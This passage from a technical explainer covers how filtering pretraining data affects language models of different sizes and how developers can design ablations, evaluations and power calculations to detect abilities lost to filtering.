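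The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, may have produced a worse model simply because it left only about 14 million tokens. The researchers therefore increased its filtered text to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left, but the unfiltered sample still produced a better model. They did not train a size-matched control on a random 13% of the sample, which would have shown how much of RefinedWeb's worse result came from having less text. That share could be large, because every model in the experiment trained on its corpus repeatedly.

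Large models can benefit even from badly damaged text. The researchers shuffled the words in additional Common Crawl documents and added this text to the original sample, in amounts up to eight times the sample's token count. This made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with every amount except the largest, where it had not trained long enough to tell. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and the researchers think a large model can learn from that. Documents made of random letter strings were less useful, but large models nearly ignored them.

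### How far the crossing point moves

With a larger corpus, training on unfiltered data takes longer to overtake training on filtered data. The table shows how long a 1-billion-parameter model had to train on unfiltered samples of three sizes before it beat the best loss that a model of the same size reached on data filtered with the RefinedWeb rules.

| Unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Tokens processed |
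|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | about 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | about 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | about 100 billion |

When the sample grew 15-fold, the training needed grew about 150-fold. An 80-million-parameter model reached a crossing point on the smallest sample but never on the largest. Larger models needed far fewer passes over the data.

Mohri and colleagues used such measurements to forecast how much compute the whole 240-trillion-token collection would need to beat its RefinedWeb version. They got about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations both when they fixed the number of training tokens per parameter at 600 and when they fixed the number of passes over the data at four. They put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 2,000 times fewer, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

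The two methods agree, but they imply very different models, which makes the agreement less reassuring. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for some 40 passes. At four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. The forecast also relies on extending a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger. Small samples contain few duplicate pages, and the experiments did not include mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The forecast is therefore little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it applies only to the RefinedWeb rules. The point at which all of Common Crawl would beat a stricter or cleverer filter is unknown.

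A strict filter can leave too little text for training long before the scale at which unfiltered text would give better results. Held notes that recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. A developer using only DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, would have to train on it 4 to 10 times, and earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four passes. Such a developer has good reason to loosen the filter.

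Larger models also seem to do better with looser filters when no text is repeated in training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares models trained on all of a web corpus with models trained on the top 3%, 10% or 30%, ranked by a score designed to favour text that helps with a set of benchmarks. The 3% filter gave the highest accuracy with little compute, and progressively looser filters overtook it as compute grew. The shift was much more gradual when the researchers fixed the model's size and only increased the number of training tokens. Model size therefore matters separately from training length, and a threshold that looks best in a small trial will often be too strict for the final model.

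### What the loss measure leaves out

The crossing-point experiments mainly measure average loss across the English part of C4, the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, which a language model wrote. C4 and FineWeb-Edu had already been filtered, and Cosmopedia did not need filtering, so the test favours filtered text. The unfiltered corpus won despite this, which makes the result more impressive. Three benchmarks of everyday reasoning and school science showed roughly the same trend, with much more noise.

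But the measure captures very little about abilities that only the discarded text can teach. The English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, and the test would not show whether a model had learned another language from them, or had learned about abuse or about dialects that are rare in C4. For those abilities the crossing point probably comes much earlier, or the unfiltered model may be ahead at every size. Welbl and colleagues' small unfiltered model, for example, predicted toxic documents better than filtered models more than three times its size. A developer who keeps a strict filter until the average loss favours a looser one may lose such abilities well before then.

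An average can also hide differences within a single kind of text. Adding shuffled documents improved the 330-million-parameter model's average loss on Common Crawl text, but the advantage disappeared on the first token of each document, where the model has no earlier text showing whether the document is shuffled.

More compute also doesn't make false text harmless. Mohri and colleagues work out when a filter would help a large model answer a factual question, assuming that the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. If *p* is the share of that text which supports the right answer, then

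reduction in loss = −ln(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

where *r* is the fraction of the wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of the right text that it keeps. With *p* = 0.9, a filter that keeps wrong text half as often as right text (*r* = 0.5) lowers the loss by only 0.05. A filter that keeps wrong text three times as often (*r* = 3) raises it by 0.18. A strict quality filter could easily do this to a specialised subject if the accurate pages happen to be badly written.

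To estimate *p*, the researchers had a language model classify Common Crawl documents that matched keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects. For each question, the model found on average 2 to 6 documents that supported the right answer and at most 0.23 that contradicted it. Removing errors could therefore help only a little in those subjects, even with a good filter. It could help more in subjects with more misinformation.

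### Why a targeted filter does more damage to a larger model

Filters built to remove one subject seem to show the opposite trend, since their effect grows with model size. In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more at each step from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's rank correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196, and the filtered model's rose by 0.071. The filtered model therefore gained about 36% as much from scaling (confidence interval 13% to 60%), compared with 99% on non-viral proteins.

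A trial with only small models would have been misleading, because the drop in mutation prediction was significant only in the two largest models. A developer who stopped at 150 million parameters could have concluded that filtering had not reduced the model's abilities. Results from the small models did correctly indicate that performance on non-viral proteins would be almost unchanged.

Language models behave in much the same way. Rathi and Radford, whose models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, found that the loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute when they had filtered out medicine. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss is proportional to *C*^(−α), where *C* is the training compute, and the filtered model's to *C*^(−β), with β smaller than α. The compute slowdown, meaning how many times less compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss, then grows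 as

slowdown ∝ *C*^(1 − β/α)

If β were half of α, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. A slowdown measured at one size therefore can't be carried over to another.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 5 billion parameters. It measures the compute ratio, the fraction of an unfiltered model's training after which that model matches the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 1 means the two models finish training with the same loss. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

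How far the ratio falls depends on what models can learn from the rest of the corpus. In a smaller experiment, with 26-million-parameter models and children's stories sorted by topic, one removed topic still had a ratio of 0.65, presumably because a story about a deadline shares most of its language with other stories. In the experiments with real text, the removed subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) made up only about 1% of the tokens, so the filtered models had almost as much text as the unfiltered ones. The RefinedWeb rules, by contrast, removed 87%.

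The damage from filtering may grow with model size only up to a point, then shrink. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents that slip past the filter, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. The protein filter, which used database labels, and the experiments by Roland and colleagues, which mostly used whole collections with known subjects, are poor tests of this because they let through less unwanted text than a web filter would.

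### One explanation for both trends

The two sets of results are consistent, because in both an unfiltered model learns more from the disputed text as compute increases. On tests of the removed subject, this widens the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. On tests of ordinary text, the unfiltered model starts behind because the poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for other things. It catches up with more compute, as this loss shrinks and the small benefits of the poor text add up.

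A simple model in Mohri and colleagues' paper makes the idea of room precise. It has to learn several separate tasks but can represent only *r* independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is

error = noise + sum of σ*ⱼ*² over every pattern *j* after the first *r*

where σ*ⱼ* is the strength of a pattern, which is greater for commoner tasks, and the patterns run from strongest to weakest. The model learns the strongest *r* patterns and misses the others.

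Suppose a corpus contains ordinary prose with strength 3, spam with strength 2 and a rare dialect with strength 1. A model with room for two patterns learns the two strongest, prose and spam. If a filter removes both the spam and the dialect, this model gets no worse at the dialect, which it never learned, so an ablation would find no loss. A model with room for three patterns learns the dialect from the unfiltered corpus, so it loses that ability when trained on the filtered one. A more precise filter that removed only the spam would let the smaller model learn the dialect, but the larger model would learn it with or without that filter.

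The example is much simpler than a language model, but it suggests how to interpret a small ablation that finds no loss. If the unfiltered model also lacks the ability, as Rathi and Radford's smaller models did on medical exams, the result is not evidence about how filtering would affect a larger model.

Accidental losses can also shrink as models grow. The same researchers found that removing medical tokens harmed a model's ability to tell medical text from other text, but that this gap closed with scale, so a small ablation would exaggerate the harm. Toxicity recognition in particular still needs to be tested at several sizes.

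### How often small models rank corpora correctly

Developers mostly use small training runs to choose between corpora. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. Some were well-known datasets such as C4, and others were variants with a stricter quality filter or without a particular source, such as code or Reddit posts. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that gave the better small model also gave the better average result across three 1-billion-parameter models.

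Averaged over ten question-answering tests, models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training one takes only about 2% of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter model, which makes them useful for screening many corpora. Their errors probably fall mostly on pairs of similar corpora, and removing one source often produces such a pair. Scores could also vary between identical 1-billion-parameter runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, enough to hide a small loss of capability.

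The accuracy also depended heavily on the test. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the large models needed. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, no small model did much better than guessing. Counting correct answers on two programming tests gave no useful signal, because small models got almost none right. Using the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer instead ranked the corpora correctly about 80% of the time. This did not help with two mathematics tests.

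The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting curves to the results at several sizes and extending them to 1 billion parameters, but none predicted better than ranking the corpora at one small size. A ranking at one size can't be used to predict where the curves will cross, though, and they often did. The largest model tested is also only a few times the size at which unfiltered text began to do better in the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, so the 80% accuracy can't be assumed to hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

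Stopping a run early is another way to save compute. For ranking corpora, Magnusson and colleagues found that a partly trained model was as useful as a smaller, fully trained one that had used the same compute. Stopping early is riskier when testing for a narrow ability. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes an 11.5-million-parameter model that could show a rare grammatical rule midway through training and later lose it, without any sign in the loss curve. If this happens in larger models too, a filter could remove a rare rule just by changing the mix of other text, even if it deleted no examples of the rule.

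None of the ten tests covers dialect or abuse. But the researchers released their models, so anyone could test the ones trained on each of the 25 corpora without pretraining anything. That would show how much these abilities vary between corpora and whether the differences grow with model size, at least up to 1 billion parameters.

### Estimating many removals at once

An ablation of 200 kinds of text would need at least 200 models, plus repeats to measure the noise. A regression can use each run to estimate the effects of many kinds of text at once. The experimenter trains many small models, each on a different mixture, and fits a formula that predicts a test result from the proportion of each kind of text. Held describes how the Marin project did this with about 1,000 small runs.

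Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested how to set up such a regression, using web text divided into up to 24 topics. Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, compared with 0.73 for 1-million-parameter models. The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of groups, and they recommend at least 3 × (groups + 1) runs. For Marin's 200 groups that is 603, so 1,000 runs should be enough if the rule holds for that many groups.

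The formula that worked best predicts the loss on each test *i*, in bits per byte of the correct answer, from the mixture *p*:

*f*ᵢ(*p*) = *c*ᵢ + exp(*a*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*p*₂ + … + *a*ᵢₘ*p*ₘ)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares of the *m* groups, and the regression estimates *c*ᵢ and the *a* values. Although the researchers used the formula to choose mixtures, it also gives an estimate of what a removal would cost:

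estimated cost of removing group *j* = *f*ᵢ(*p* without *j*) − *f*ᵢ(*p*)

where the other shares grow in proportion to fill the gap. A separate formula for each test predicted new mixtures better than one formula for the average (a correlation of 0.98 against 0.87). This is encouraging for anyone interested in a single ability, although their 52 tests covered only mathematics, code and common-sense questions.

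The estimate is more trustworthy if some of the small runs left out group *j*. Otherwise the formula extrapolates to a share of zero. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with web topics, designs that dropped some topics from each run gave better predictions and better final mixtures than designs that always included every topic.

Two other results suggest how much can be learned from groups this broad. *Nemotron-CLIMB*, which also searches for mixtures with small models, reports a 5% improvement over random sampling when targeting a single field such as the social sciences. According to *Organize the Web* (2025), up to 84% of the benefit of one educational quality filter remains when a corpus only copies the filter's mix of topics and formats, so a regression over groups could capture most of what that filter does. Copying the mix worked considerably worse for the DCLM quality filter, whose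 effect must depend more on which documents it picks within each group.

An accidental loss is likely to involve a small set of pages within a group. If the only pages that teach an ability make up a thousandth of one group, changing the group's share barely changes how many of them a small model reads, and the effect is too small to distinguish from noise. The regression formula also treats any two helpful groups as partial substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less valuable, and it can't represent an ability that needs both. A regression is therefore best used to pick out the groups whose removal looks harmful. The developer can then train matched models, at more than one size, with and without those groups.

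## Choosing evaluations that show the loss

Standard benchmarks weren't designed to test any particular filter, so a developer who compares matched models only on those benchmarks can miss an ability that one model has and the other lacks. Reading the discarded text can suggest which abilities to test, though it doesn't show which ones a model has lost.

### Building tests from the discarded text

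The work takes five steps, and the developer has to finish the first three before training anything.

1. Draw a sample of the discarded text and an equally large sample of the text that passed the filter.
2. Sort both samples into groups by topic, by dialect and by kind of text, such as forum posts, recipes or song lyrics.
3. Hold out part of each group, so that no model trains on it.
4. Train the matched models and compare their loss on each held-out group.
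5. Turn the groups with the largest gaps into task tests.

The European Portuguese study by Vinagre and colleagues is a good example for the early steps. They ran four existing models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, over removed and surviving documents. They sampled 10,000 documents per filter, keeping the reasons for removal in their original proportions and leaving out duplicates so that one copied page couldn't dominate. For each set, they recorded each model's loss in bits per byte and how often its first guess for the next token was right.

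Comparing several models guards against mistaking a model's familiarity with the text for a property of the text. AMALIA had trained on text from the same collection, and it predicted the surviving documents much better than the other models did. OLMo 2, trained on English, did worst on every set, but the order of difficulty was the same. That order therefore probably reflects the text rather than what a particular model had already learned.

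In an ablation, the developer would replace the four outside models with the matched ones. The sample should also be random, perhaps with extra documents that only just failed the filter, whereas Vinagre and colleagues took the worst-scoring documents. A sample of 10,000 is enough to notice any common kind of document. If one in 1,000 discarded documents is of a certain kind, the sample will contain about ten, and the developer can then search the rest of the discarded text for more. A kind that makes up one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing.

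Documents are easiest to group by vocabulary, which is how Dodge and colleagues sorted C4's blocked documents. But a cluster of medical pages may mix hospital leaflets with patients' forum posts, and a filter may remove only the posts. It helps to combine topic with a second label, such as the quality bands Held describes for the Marin project. *AboutMe* (2024) groups pages by what their writers say about themselves on the site's "about" page. It then examines separately whose pages remain when a developer keeps only the top-scoring tenth, and whose are removed when the developer drops only the bottom tenth.

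Evaluation groups for dialects should include text from more than one source. Deas and colleagues collected African American English from dialogue, hip hop lyrics and social media to see whether filters behaved differently on each. A model trained on filtered text could likewise get worse at lyrics while staying good at dialogue.

A filter's label is a poor guide to which groups of removed documents will be large. *DETER* sets its medical filter strictly enough to catch 99% of medical documents, but on labelled test documents, only 45% of what it then removes is medical. Any accidental loss of capability would come mainly from the other 55%.

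The unfiltered model trains on the discarded documents. If the test documents are among them, it may have memorized some, and the gap between it and the filtered model will exaggerate the loss of ability. Removing the exact test documents from the training data isn't enough, because the web is full of copies. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the test examples of well-known benchmarks and found 15% of the reference summaries in a news benchmark and more than half of the sentences in a test built from Wikipedia. A safer method is to hold out whole websites and then delete close copies of their pages from every training corpus.

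For each group, the developer calculates the loss gap between the filtered and unfiltered models and subtracts the gap on ordinary text that passed the filter:

excess gap(*g*) = loss gap(*g*) − loss gap(retained text)

With the strictest toxicity filter of Welbl and colleagues, loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic. Subtracting the first increase from the second, which leaves about 0.73, roughly removes the general weakness that comes from a smaller corpus, though a size-matched control does this better.

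A large excess gap means that the filtered model predicts this kind of text unusually badly, which may not matter to its users. To find out, the developer has to read some of the documents and consider what people would want from a model that had learned from them. For a gap on patients' forums, a test could ask about side effects, and for a gap on online arguments, it could ask the model to tell insults from jokes. *Deep Ignorance* similarly wrote test questions from the abstracts of biology papers.

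Readers' notes on what would be lost by removing a text could be turned into tests. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it. One wanted to keep a practical health text that Dolma's filter had flagged, because removing it would mean a "loss of health related infos for people with the condition". Another thought that removing a different text would lose some political points of view.

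### When nobody knows what the filter targets

If a filter is meant to remove virology, the developer can guess that the model may also lose medical knowledge and write tests for it by hand. The developer can't do this for a third-party classifier that has an unknown fault or that someone has tampered with, because the missing subject could be anything. The discarded text may be the only evidence of what it is.

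Suppose a filter removes 5% of a corpus, and its classifier rejects every document about one small religious minority. If these make up one in 10,000 documents, a labelled test set of 5,000 will more likely than not contain none of them, so neither the classifier's measured accuracy nor benchmark averages will reveal the fault. But the documents are 20 times as common in the discarded text as in the whole corpus, so a sample of 10,000 discarded documents should contain about 20 of them, while a sample of retained text will contain none.

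Twenty documents are too few to form a cluster of their own when the average cluster has 200. A more sensitive check is to compare how often each name and unusual word appears in the two samples. Dodge and colleagues did something close to this with 22 patterns for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern, they measured how strongly a mention was associated with removal by C4's blocklist. A developer who suspects tampering would have to run the comparison over the whole vocabulary, because the researchers chose patterns based on what they already expected to find.

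Running a second filter over the same text also helps, because the documents that only one filter rejects are likely to include mistakes the other doesn't make. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Dolma's filter was the only one to flag the health text. This check can't find mistakes that the filters share, such as the low ratings many of them give African American English.

All of this requires the discarded text, which a team may have deleted or never received. A developer who buys or downloads a filtered corpus should ask for a random sample of what the supplier removed. Without one, the developer can only run the supplier's filter on fresh web pages, if the supplier will share the filter.

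### Why a small gap in loss proves little

Comparing the loss on two kinds of text reveals almost nothing about which is more useful, as the repetitive, easily predicted text in the Portuguese study showed. Vinagre and colleagues also split their finished corpus by quality score, and AMALIA's top prediction was right 68% of the time on mid-scoring documents but only 63% on the highest-scoring ones. Hugging Face's guide *The Smol Training Playbook* similarly notes that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the text is easier to predict, but isn't necessarily more capable.

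Comparing two models on the same text avoids this problem. A large gap is good evidence of a loss, but a small gap is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Welbl and colleagues proved this for output filters, which check what a model writes without changing the model.

Suppose that the model writes a text *x* of *n* tokens with probability *p*(*x*). The filter accepts every text it considers harmless. It accepts a flagged text only with a small probability ε, and otherwise the model tries again. The probability that *x* comes out at the end is

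*p*(*x*) × *c*(*x*) / *Z*

where *c*(*x*) is the chance that the filter accepts *x*, and *Z* is the average of that chance over everything the model writes. *Z* can't be more than 1, and *c*(*x*) is never less than ε, so the new probability is at least ε × *p*(*x*). Taking logarithms and dividing by the length gives

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / *n*

With ε = 0.1 and a document of 100 tokens, the limit is 2.3/100, or 0.023. Such a filter could make the model write about a topic about a tenth as often, while raising the loss on documents about that topic by about 1%. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the topic would practically vanish, but the limit would still be only 0.18 for 100 tokens and 0.018 for 1,000. These limits are small because the penalty applies once per document and is averaged over all its tokens.

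The bound holds no matter how biased the classifier is, even if, in an example from Welbl and colleagues, it flags every text that mentions a female actor. In their tests, an output filter with ε = 10⁻⁸ and a toxicity threshold of 0.05 raised the loss on Wikipedia sentences about each of six groups by at most 0.05.

The result partly applies to training data. If a new model were trained on the filtered outputs and learned them perfectly, it would have the same small gap and the same missing topic. Real models don't learn perfectly and predict unfamiliar text worse than the bound suggests, which is why the gap on toxic documents reached 0.90.

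One way to detect a missing topic is to sum the loss over each document instead of averaging it over tokens, because averaging dilutes the extra loss from an unlikely subject in long documents. Another is to sample a few thousand texts from each model without a prompt and sort them into the same groups as the discarded text. If 1% of the unfiltered model's texts concern a topic and 0.1% of the filtered model's do, 2,000 texts from each should include about 20 and 2 on that topic.

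Loss-based tests can also favour one filtering method over another. Rathi and Radford point out that their token filter has an advantage on such tests because it intervenes directly on the loss for medical tokens, so they also used multiple-choice and open questions. Their loss tests used papers from PubMed for medicine, bioRxiv for the neighbouring subject of biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else. A language model then removed medical documents from the other sets and non-medical ones from PubMed, since a few misplaced documents could blur the difference between subjects.

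### Which tests go with which filter

Some losses have turned up often enough that a developer should test for them whatever the discarded text looks like.

| Filter | Tests that should accompany the ablation |
|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier or word blocklist | Recognising abuse as well as writing it, with both implicit and deliberately difficult examples; loss on several dialects and on text about minorities; medicine and law |
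| Quality classifier | Questions about stories; slang and informal writing; specialist research as well as school science |
| Language filter | Places, objects and customs outside the countries where the language is spoken; the removed languages themselves |
| Opt-out, copyright or source filter | Facts that few other sites repeat; medicine; facts from tables and lists; long fiction |
| Filter for a dangerous subject | The target subject, with open questions as well as multiple choice; everyday knowledge in neighbouring subjects; refusals; separate results for each subfield |
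| Formatting and repetition rules | Mathematical notation, code, tables, poems and lyrics |
| Outside classifier with unknown faults | Loss on every group in the discarded text, including those that seem unrelated to the filter's purpose |

Test sets for the same ability can give different results, as DynaHate and Toxigen did after strict toxicity filtering, so each ability needs at least one hard test and one easy one. A hard test alone may not show the loss, because a small unfiltered model may score no better than guessing on it. Results for each subfield are also needed, because an average can hide which subfields got worse. In one case, a single family of viruses accounted for most of the drop.

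An ability can also look different when a model is fine-tuned than when it is prompted. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples shows what the model can learn with help, and may undo part of the filter's effect. Prompting without examples shows what the model can already do, and is how most people would use it. A company that plans to fine-tune its moderation model should care mostly about fine-tuned performance, but a developer has to measure both to see the filter's full effect.

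The two models must get identical prompts. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can shift a model's score by up to 7 points, according to Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide to testing language models. Scoring rules matter even more. When Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%.

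Controls should resemble the test in everything except the subject. Rathi and Radford compared their models' answers to common health questions with the same models' answers to ordinary requests, chosen for their similar form. This let them rule out a general failure to answer short questions.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose that the unfiltered model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, and the developer wants to notice if the filtered model scores 78%. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the developer treats the two models' answers as unrelated, the number of questions for each model is

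*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. This gives 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.172) / 0.0004, or about 6,500 questions. (Using the 80% model's variance for both gives 6,300.) Of the nine main benchmarks that Hugging Face lists for its ablations, only three are that long, and it uses just 1,000 questions from most of them to save time. With 1,000 questions, the smallest fall from 80% that a developer could reliably detect is about 5 points.

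Both models can answer the same questions, however, and they tend to get the same ones right. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the calculation for this case. The sum in square brackets becomes

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on each question. If ρ is 0.5, the test needs about 3,250 questions instead of 6,500. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, pairing reduced the number by a median factor of 2.15.

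Kotawala also warns that some common calculators leave out the variance of one of the models. Multiplying their result by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing then gives half the questions needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with ρ at 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

The standard test for paired answers is McNemar's. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that it uses only the questions on which the models disagree. In the example, the filtered model would lose about 303 of the 3,250 questions and gain about 238. Dividing the net loss of 65 questions by the square root of the 541 disagreements gives 2.8, which is above the 1.96 threshold for significance.

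Those 541 questions are more informative than the net loss. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases. The share of questions on which the two models differed was typically about five times the net difference in accuracy. In 145 cases the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. Filter developers should therefore sort the lost and gained questions by subject. If the filtered model loses mostly questions about one subject and gains questions about others, the net score can stay the same even though the model has lost an ability.

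An insignificant difference doesn't show that the filter did no harm, because a short test will find nothing either way. To claim that a loss is small, the developer has to say in advance how small and then test for that. Singh gives the number of questions needed to show that two equally good models differ by less than a margin *m*:

*n* = (1.64 + 0.84)² × *d* / *m*²

where *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one of the models is right. For MMLU, *d* was typically 0.14 in the compressed models, so a margin of 2 points needs about 2,160 questions and a margin of 1 point needs four times as many. Two models pretrained on different corpora probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. They would then need more questions, and more again if the filter did cause a small loss.

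Losses are harder to detect in small groups of questions. If a tenth of a 1,000-question test concerns one subject, the developer has only 100 questions on it, which Open Evals describes as the usual minimum for an automatic benchmark. Even with pairing and ρ at 0.5, 100 questions can reliably detect a fall from 80% only if it is about 12 points or more. A developer who suspects a loss in that subject should write more questions about it instead of making the whole test longer.

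Asking each question several times also helps if a model's answers vary between attempts. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), asking each question ten times instead of once reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

If 50 groups are each tested at a 5% false-alarm rate, two or three will look damaged by chance. Dividing that rate by 50 fixes this but more than doubles the number of questions needed for each group. Finding suspicious groups with one half of the held-out documents, then testing only those groups on the other half, usually takes fewer questions.

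Questions written from the same document aren't independent either. On a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the test to detect reliably. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number to 6. Adding questions also doesn't replace training with several seeds.

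### Signal and noise in existing benchmarks

Not all of the tests have to be new. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a way to tell which existing benchmarks can separate models in small experiments. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

over a set of models trained with similar compute, and

noise = standard deviation of the last few scores / their average

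for one model measured at intervals near the end of training. These scores can move a good deal. One of their 1-billion-parameter models varied by 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, over its last 30 saved versions. Measuring this noise needs no extra training, and it closely tracked the noise between models trained with different seeds.

Heineman and colleagues compared the signal-to-noise ratio with how often results from small models identified the better of two corpora, using the 25 corpora that Magnusson and colleagues trained models on. The ratio correlated with this accuracy at 0.79, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

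Heineman and colleagues often improved the ratio by measuring the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, instead of counting right answers. Changing the scoring had also helped Magnusson and colleagues on programming tests. The table shows how often, with the new scoring, a 150-million-parameter model agreed with a 1-billion-parameter model about which corpus was better.

| Benchmark | Counting right answers | Loss on the correct answer |
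|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Hugging Face dropped SocialIQA from its ablations because it was too noisy, and left GSM8K out of its smallest ablations. These figures suggest that a different score might have made both usable. For small models, Hugging Face uses a milder version of the same idea, checking which answer option is most likely according to the model without listing the options in the prompt.

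Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes how the company chose benchmarks for ablations in nine languages. According to Open Evals, the team trained 49 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, tried 185 tasks, and kept those that gave a reliable signal early in training.

- **Steady improvement.** Scores should rise as training goes on, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and training step.
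- **Low noise.** The average score should be more than 20 times its standard deviation between seeds, except on tasks where the model writes its own answer.
- **Better than guessing.** Scores should be at least three standard deviations above chance.
- **Stable rankings.** The order of the models should change little from one checkpoint to the next. The team set no minimum for this.

Heineman and colleagues define "signal-to-noise ratio" differently from Hugging Face. If every model scores 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 1, Hugging Face's ratio is a high 60, but Heineman and colleagues' is close to zero because the test doesn't separate the models. The second definition is more useful for an ablation, provided that some of the models really differ in the ability.

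Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects ranked corpora better than the whole test, and that half of the 20 subjects with the most errors in their questions were also among the 20 noisiest by their measure. Dropping noisy subjects makes sense for choosing between whole corpora, but the dropped subjects may include the one that a filter removed. Even a good test of that subject would show no signal if their 25 corpora all covered it equally well.

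The developer can check whether a test detects the loss of an ability by training one more small model without a group of texts known to teach that ability. If the test doesn't show the loss, the developer should make it longer, change its scoring, or replace it.
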